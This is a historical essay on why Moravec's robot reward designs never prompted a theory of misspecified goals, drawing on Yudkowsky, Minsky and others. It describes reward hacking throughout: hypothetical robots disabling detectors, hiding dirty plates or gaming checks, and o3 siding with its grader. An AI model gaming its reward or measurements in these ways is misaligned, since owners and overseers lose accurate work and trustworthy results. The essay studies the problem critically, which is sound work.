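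By July 1999, members of the list were arguing about whether robots could or should be made to obey. Billy Brown had written that building rules into a robot works only if the robot is less intelligent than its makers, and that it is immoral to try. Chris Fedeli saw Asimov-style laws as a deliberate version of what evolution had done in making people able to live with others. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *Robots in Social Positions*, took Moravec's side and used his examples, among them Deep Blue and a program that drove a car. If engineers could make these machines do as they were told, he saw no reason why a more skilful machine should be different. He proposed giving a robot a dog's drive, "make my master happy", and a moral code imprinted so firmly that nobody could revoke it.

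Bradbury wanted makers to prove that a robot was harmless before letting it into the street, and a committee to approve any new behaviour the robot invented. He also warned that a robot free to develop its own morality might decide that people are unreliably moral and that eliminating them is the moral thing to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a 19-year-old writer on AI, answered him on the same thread that day. Yudkowsky (1999) argued that nothing that can learn can have an irrevocable moral code. Even if the code stays exactly as written, the robot applies it through concepts and perceptions that change. Suppose a rule protects humans, and the robot's idea of a human narrows slightly as it learns. The robot will still obey the rule perfectly, but it will stop protecting somebody. Clarke had found the same weakness in Asimov's novels, where a manufacturer could alter the definition on purpose,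 whereas in Yudkowsky's argument the definition can change through learning alone.

He also thought simple goals like "make my master happy" would begin to malfunction at a surprisingly low level of intelligence, as soon as a machine could reason about abstract goals. He gave no worked example, which Bradbury could fairly have asked for, but he did make a general claim about goals, which the 1993 discussion had lacked.

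He concluded from this that humanity should create a superintelligence "as fast as possible". He wrote that humanity would either create one or destroy itself by some other means, so creating one was its best chance. When Bradbury raised the danger that robots might eliminate people, he answered, "We accept that risk." He was the sharpest critic of built-in obedience in this exchange, but he did not yet offer a safer alternative.

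Few roboticists would have seen these messages. Moravec had been on the mailing list in 1993, and its members read his books, but a theory was hard to find among dozens of posts a day.

### Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*

Two years later, Yudkowsky had changed his priorities. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he tried to work out how to design the goals of a machine that could improve itself. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had helped to found the year before, published the book-length document online.

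He rejected pain and pleasure as the basis for such goals. He argued that people assume a mind needs them because human minds evolved with them. They are useful for learning which actions succeed, but a machine can learn that by correcting its predictions. An action is then desirable only to the extent that the machine predicts it will serve a goal.

Suppose the dishwashing robot's goal is clean dishes, worth 100 points a load, and it believes that a quick rinse cleans them 60% of the time. Rinsing is then worth 60 points. After finding grease on several loads, the robot lowers its estimate to 20%, and the value of rinsing falls to 20 points. It can give up the habit without a pain signal. In Moravec's suite, by contrast, finishing quickly triggers a pleasure signal that strengthens the habit even if the dishes are still greasy.

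This design would also remove a robot's reason to trigger its own reward, as the rats did with their lever. A robot whose goal is clean dishes gains nothing by switching off its dirt detector, because it can predict that the dishes will stay dirty. This assumes that the goal refers to the dishes themselves. If engineers can define the goal only by what the detector reports, the robot again has a reason to switch the detector off.

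Someone must still give the machine the right top-level goal, and Yudkowsky considered this the central difficulty. He proposed that the machine treat its stated goals as an imperfect description of what its programmers meant, and their corrections as evidence about that meaning. If a robot built this way met the goal "no dirty plate is in the kitchen" by moving the plates to the garage, it would have a reason to listen when its owner said that this was not what the goal meant.

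*Creating Friendly AI* addressed misspecified goals as a general problem and proposed a structure for handling them, but it contained no working program or experiments. It was written for people who hoped to build a superintelligence and did not appear in a robotics journal. In Moravec's 2003 encyclopaedia article, the robot still set out candles because it liked to please its owner.

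## Why did the designs not lead to a theory of misspecified goals?

Moravec never explained why he relied on rewards and rules without asking, in general, what happens when a reward or rule is wrong. Any explanation must be inferred, and his writing on robots, markets and evolution supports six. Some, such as his habit of repairing failures one at a time, would have kept him from noticing the problem. Others, such as his belief that machines should eventually replace people, would have let him notice it without worrying much.

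### Six months without a misstep

Moravec learned a way of dealing with failure from commercial robots. In 2000 he described how engineers fix a robot's most frequent failure, which reveals rarer ones, and then fix those in turn. Some robots had worked for years without a fault after this process. Customers set the standard by demanding six months without trouble, and Moravec considered a failure after that acceptable.

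Suppose a delivery robot gets stuck in a corner 12 times a year, loses its way 6 times, rolls over somebody's foot 3 times and falls down the stairs once. Engineers fix the most frequent failure first.

| Failures repaired | Missteps per year | Average time between missteps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 17 days |
| Corners | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Corners, losing its way | 4 | 3 months |
| Corners, losing its way, feet | 1 | 12 months |

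Three repairs take the robot well past the six-month standard, although it still falls down the stairs once a year.

The method works because repairing one failure doesn't affect the others. Fixing a robot's trouble with corners doesn't make stairs more dangerous. But when a robot learns from rewards, blocking its best trick makes the next-best one worth learning. A second camera, for example, would only teach the dishwashing robot to hide its greasy plates in the dark.

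The standard also counts only events that somebody recognizes as missteps. A robot that leaves grease on the plates every night but never gets stuck, lost or damaged could meet the standard for years.

Moravec's plan for corporate law follows the same pattern, since people would correct loopholes as they found them during a "period of tuning". He knew that repair had limits. The robots that ran for years followed only prearranged routes, and a blocked corridor could still confuse them. He also wanted factories to use simulations to find faults in conditioning suites before customers did, but this was still a search for individual faults. This explanation deserves a lot of weight because it fits both his working life and the remedies he proposed.

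### Competence looked like the hard part

For most of Moravec's career, his robots could do very little. He told Platt that he had spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot to cross a room, and that by 1979 it succeeded three times out of four. His robots of the early 1980s were still "brittle". An unlucky combination of sensor errors could give a robot a false belief, and it would run into a wall while "being sure that it was right". The robot's goal of avoiding the wall was sound, but it was wrong about where the wall was.

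Moravec explained other kinds of misbehaviour in the same way. In 1991, he gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Adding those models would correct the error, but a program rewarded for the number of prescriptions it wrote would prescribe the antibiotic even with them.

Moravec's experiments with machine learning gave him little reason to distrust scores. By 2000, his laboratory had a program that made a three-dimensional map of a room from about 20 pairs of camera images. It divided the room into about eight million small cells and marked about 100,000 of them as occupied. It also adjusted its own settings to improve the map, which required a score.

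Moravec used colour to check the map. If a cell really is part of a red chair, images taken from different places will all show red there. If the map has a solid cell where there is only air, each image shows a different piece of the background behind it, so the colours disagree. If the map leaves out part of the chair, the chair's red appears on different parts of the wall behind it in different images, so the wall's colours disagree too. The program therefore looked for the settings that minimised the total disagreement.

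Moravec wanted an accurate map but measured the agreement of colours instead. The substitute worked because the program could change only how it interpreted its measurements. A robot with arms could also have increased the agreement by painting the whole room white. Moravec's second-generation robots were to have arms, and their rewards would depend on a world they could rearrange.

In his 2003 encyclopaedia article, Moravec described this kind of learning in general terms. A program that already does nearly the right thing has "adjustment knobs", and it learns by turning them "to improve measured performance". He did not discuss what happens if measured performance improves while real performance gets worse. In the same article, he called Rodney Brooks's insectlike robots at MIT unsuitable as models for larger and more dangerous machines. His objection was again about perception, because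 the robots' sensors were easily misled, which made them erratic.

The public debate over Moravec's work was also mostly about whether machines could think. According to Platt, many critics flatly said that a machine could never be conscious. The mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued that computers could not match human understanding, called some of Moravec's ideas "horrific". In *Robots Rising*, Molloy (2001) reposted an interview in which the questioner enjoyed Moravec's "constant jabs" at Penrose in the 1999 book. Having to keep arguing that intelligent machines were possible may have left Moravec less time to ask what goals they might have.

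The emphasis on competence explains why Moravec thought so little about how a mouse-like robot might cheat. It can't fully explain why his designs didn't lead to a theory of misspecified goals, because about half of each long article is about machines more capable than people. No roboticist would expect a superintelligent company to fail at basic tasks like navigation.

### Machines that share human values

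Moravec also had a theory of where a robot's values would come from. In 1991 he wrote that people have two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture, and that culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and machines. He thought culture already contained far more information than the genes, and that it could survive without biology once a robot was fully intelligent.

On this view, a robot would acquire values the way it acquires skills, by growing up among people. If upbringing supplies the right goals, engineers don't need a theory of how to specify them. Moravec's claim became stronger over time. In 1991 he described the machines as sharing people's goals and "being shaped by" their values. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted that they would "share our goals and values".

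A robot can learn what people value without coming to value it. Culture also transmits things people wish they could be rid of. A robot that grows up in an ordinary household might learn that honesty matters, that it is fine to tell the neighbours you are busy when you aren't, and that whoever cuts the cake gets the biggest slice. Something has to determine which of these lessons it adopts.

Moravec's robots would enjoy serving people without having a vote. He noted that keeping a human being in that position takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, so the robots would get their taste for service from engineers, not from an upbringing in human culture. He told Blair that some human emotions would be undesirable in a robot, but he wanted fear, which would make it cautious, and love, which would make it attentive to its owner. Somebody would have to decide which emotions to leave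 out. Moravec also predicted that robots would develop purposes of their own.

Language models have since provided a partial test of the idea. They learn people's culture from human writing, on a scale that Moravec didn't describe, but this was not enough to stop OpenAI's o3 from increasingly siding with its grader as reinforcement learning went on.

Moravec's belief that robots would inherit human values is probably the best explanation for his confidence. It explains the conditioning suites less well, because a robot that reliably picked up its values from people wouldn't need modules to define its likes and dislikes.

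### Customers, regulators and rival companies

Moravec expected customers to help control robots through their choices about what to buy. He told Platt that people could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and then whether to upgrade to one that learns. In 1993, he wrote that the robots living among people would be consumer products, "programmed to please the customers". He had already seen this safeguard work when customers rejected the robots that fell down stairs.

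Customers can reject a robot only for faults they notice. Suppose one company sells a robot that washes both sides of every plate in 30 minutes, and another sells a robot that wipes only the fronts in 15. At a demonstration, both sets of plates look clean, so the faster robot will probably sell better. A neighbour who can't sleep because a robot is vacuuming upstairs has no say, because the neighbour didn't buy it.

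Moravec relied on governments to deal with larger dangers. When Blair asked whether people could control the greed of robot companies, Moravec said that international regulations could prevent the worst dangers to poorer countries, and suggested organizations like the United Nations or the World Bank. Despite what he called his "free-market reflexes", he thought redistribution was the only answer to mass unemployment. Redistribution was a serious answer to who would get the money, but it didn't address what the companies would be trying to do. In his 1999 magazine article, Moravec gave people a "pivotal role" in writing the laws that would govern companies. His police clauses would leave enforcement partly to rival machines.

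These answers leave the problem to customers, regulators, legislators or other companies, so they make a theory of goals seem less urgent for a roboticist. But Moravec also wanted to build the law into companies' motives, and he foresaw that companies would learn to manipulate the customers who were supposed to discipline them. In 2000 he wrote that tame superintelligences would require planning and maintenance and that "it's time to pay attention", but he then turned at once to the wild intelligences and offered no plan. Trust in outside controls helps to explain why he postponed the work, but not why he described it as drafting good laws instead of finding out how goals go wrong.

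### Successors and the comet

In his 1988 book, Moravec had already accepted that machines would replace people. He described a future in which humanity's "artificial progeny" had usurped it, and insisted that this would not be oblivion.

Moravec argued for succession partly on grounds of survival. He told Platt that Earth might not remain habitable, because of climatic shifts, an unstable sun, incurable diseases or a large comet. "Sooner or later," he said, something would come along "that we cannot deal with". Machines could live in places where people couldn't. In 2000 he called them humanity's "best chance for a long-term future", and gave this as the reason for people to "bow out". By this reasoning, spending an extra century perfecting the machines' goals would also be risky, because a disaster could strike in that time.

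But the argument holds only if the machines' goals are good. Suppose a comet destroys life on Earth, and the only survivors are a paint company's asteroid factories. They go on making paint for a million years because nobody specified how much was enough. Hardly anything that people cared about has survived with them. Someone who wants machines to carry on humanity's future has more reason to study how goals go wrong, because nobody will be left to correct a mistake.

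Moravec could set this worry aside because he expected the successors to keep most human values. His welcome for them therefore adds little to the previous explanation, except that he expected tame machines to look after people only for a while. A designer can rely on supervision and repair much more if control has to last a century rather than forever.

### Mosquitoes and a boulder

Moravec also doubted that anybody could steer events very far. He told Platt that people like him might have a little influence, "but we're like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He thought progress happens to people the way natural evolution does. In 2000 he considered intelligent machines inevitable "barring cataclysms", because each step towards them was likely to benefit those who made, sold or used it.

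Moravec also expected evolution to decide which goals would last. In 1994, he wrote that the machines in space would redesign themselves deliberately, but that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". He thought even a superintelligence would foresee the future only dimly, especially where it involved beings more complex than itself. Machines that made big mistakes, or too many small ones, would perish. If nobody can foresee which goals will work, a theory of the right goals may seem pointless.

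Selection determines which goals last, but a goal can last without being good. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) describes an octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death. If scientists remove a certain gland, it eats again and lives twice as long. Natural selection favours genes that leave many descendants, so it favours the octopus's survival only when that helps spread its genes. Selection among machines might likewise favour the survival of the people living among them only when that helped the machines multiply.

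Minsky took evolution as seriously as Moravec did, but he wrote that people could now design systems based on "unnatural selection", which can use explicit plans and goals. Moravec was not consistently fatalistic either. He put the probability of his projection at no less than 50 percent, which allows for other outcomes. He also told Platt that the stability of a world run by robot corporations would depend on how people created them.

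### Kitchens and asteroids

The explanations apply to different parts of Moravec's forecast. He wanted household robots to work well and companies on Earth to support retired people, so he had good reason to care about faulty rewards in those cases, but he still did not describe a robot that exploits one. His views on succession and evolution can't explain this omission, because they concern humanity's heirs and selection among machines in space. His experience of repair and perception can explain it.

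Moravec saw clearly that a company's built-in laws would lose their force in space, but he proposed little more than a possible planetary defence. For space, unlike for Earth, his reasons for not worrying explain more than any failure to notice the problem.

When Moravec wrote of a "well-designed" conditioning suite in 2000, he may have meant the word as shorthand for his earlier warning about entangled modules, or he may have stopped thinking about that problem, and his wording is consistent with both.

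Moravec's reply about malfunctions is also ambiguous. Platt had asked about loopholes and outright cheating together, and "some kind of malfunction" is a reasonable answer only to the part about cheating. Platt typed on a laptop while Moravec talked and then turned the conversation into a magazine article, so the exact order of questions and answers may not be reliable.

The texts also don't show whether Moravec welcomed the machines because he trusted their values, or whether his wish to welcome them came first and led to that trust. Platt similarly wondered whether Moravec's wish to become more than human came before the proof that it was a good idea. Moravec joked that his endorphin levels might have been "misadjusted early on in life".

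### Minsky, Albus and Kurzweil

Minsky's 1994 essay appeared in *Scientific American*, five years before Moravec's article in the same magazine. Minsky adopted Moravec's idea that intelligent machines will be humanity's "mind-children", and asked what they should know, how many of them people should make, and "who should decide their attributes?" He did not answer these questions or propose any system of rewards.

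He worried more about how quickly machines could multiply. If a machine that can build anything takes a week to copy itself, the number of machines doubles every week and reaches about a billion after 30 weeks. Minsky warned that people must always take care with things that can reproduce. This problem of control would arise even if every machine had exactly the goal its makers intended.

The closest thing to a safeguard in the essay is Minsky's view that a mind has higher-level parts that monitor the others, reformulate problems when necessary and correct bugs. A robot built this way could detect that it was stuck in a corner and try something else. But its monitor could detect that the robot was pursuing the wrong goal only if somebody had given it a better description of the goal than the rest of the robot had.

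Minsky knew how badly instructions could go wrong. Two years before the essay, he had written the deleted chapters about the robot Robin. The essay includes the novel in its reading list but contains nothing like those chapters. A problem's absence from a popular article is therefore weak evidence that the writer was unaware of it, and this applies to Moravec's articles too. But Minsky's other writing shows he had thought about the problem, while the closest thing in Moravec's articles is the 1993 warning about entangled modules.

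James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had a design more like Moravec's. His model of an intelligent machine included a value-judgment module, which estimated the costs, risks and benefits of possible plans. Like Moravec's robot corporations, it kept planning separate from values. But when Moravec mentioned Albus in 1993, it was for his proposal to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries, not for the value-judgment module.

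In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil also based his forecast on the growth of computing power. He expected people to merge with their machines, which would make the problem of instructing a separate machine less important. He therefore had less need than Moravec for a design like the conditioning suite.

Kurzweil alarmed one influential reader, the computer scientist Bill Joy. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated the start of his anxiety to the day he met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would make humans an endangered species, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous research. Readers can accept or reject that proposal without asking how a reward goes wrong.

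Some enthusiasts dismissed such fears outright. Beneath the interview that he reposted, Molloy listed "useless hypotheses", among them phlogiston, "scientific relinquishment" and "malevolent AI". Moravec did not write the list, but it shows how easily people could dismiss the danger if they thought of it as malice. They could overlook a robot that wipes only the fronts of the plates, because it bears no ill will.

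### Moravec after 2000

Moravec did not change his position in the interview that Molloy posted in November 2001. He promised a new book in 2008 and another in 2018, by which time he expected the first robots that "learn like Skinner's rats". The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained rats to press a lever by rewarding them with food. An experimenter chose what to reward and watched the results, whereas a household robot would have only its modules and an owner who is often away.

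Moravec also said in the interview that psychologists, designers and experts in particular jobs would become more important to robotics as robots spread. Some of them might have asked better questions about rewards than roboticists did. Moravec himself was still trying to make robots run for months between errors. In February 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a Pittsburgh company that developed carts for moving goods. A customer would teach a cart its route by pushing it through the building once.

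The encyclopaedia article Moravec finished that July repeats the conditioning suite almost unchanged, including the phrase "well-designed". In it, he credited Asimov with setting a new standard of plausibility about how hard intelligent robots would be to build and what problems they might cause. He also asked why people in the West seemed more afraid of humanlike machines than people in Japan, and suggested religion and bad memories of early factories as reasons. These may explain the fear well, but they don't show whether it is justified.

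*Scientific American* reprinted Moravec's article in a 2008 special report on robots, but a reprint is weak evidence that he still agreed with all of it. According to *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), he has been publicly silent for almost two decades, though in April 2026 he agreed to an interview with a journalist. His silence doesn't show whether he has changed his mind. A direct answer from him would be better evidence than the inferences above.

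### What a theory would have required

People who have seen modern systems game their rewards can easily overestimate how obvious the problem was in the 1990s. By 1960 Wiener had given several good examples, more than enough for a warning. A theory also needs a way to state the problem, a reason to expect it in new machines, and enough evidence to check that reason.

To state the problem, a theorist must distinguish the reward, R, from what the owner actually wants, U. A goal is misspecified, in the sense that matters, when the behaviour with the highest R has a much lower U than some other behaviour the robot could have chosen. The reinforcement learning of the 1990s usually had only R, because the reward defined the task. Even the 1999 theorem on added rewards assumed that the original reward was correct. Ng and Russell went further in 2000 with methods for working out what reward a person's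 behaviour seems to serve. These methods treat the reward as an unknown that a machine can get wrong.

A theory would also have to explain why the problem gets worse as machines improve. Moravec's robots choose between versions of each step, and adding versions multiplies the ways they can attempt a job. Suppose one in every 10,000 ways earns a high reward without getting the job done. A robot with five steps and three versions of each has 243 ways to attempt the job. The chance that any of them is a cheat is about 2%, so most owners would never see one. With ten versions of each step, the robot has 100,000 ways, and about ten of them would be cheats.

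Moravec could have done this arithmetic, but he lacked a realistic figure to replace one in 10,000 and machines from which to get one. Commercial robots had about 10 MIPS and could track only a few landmarks on each stretch of their routes. Only a few dozen small groups were working on robots that could find their own way. Simulated learners had begun to produce examples, such as the bicycle that rode in circles, but these examples were scattered across several fields.

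It would be unfair to blame Moravec for not producing a general theory, but it is fairer to ask why he missed the particular case in his own example. To see what his example suite leaves out, he needed only to imagine the robot that would score best under it and consider the state of its dishes.
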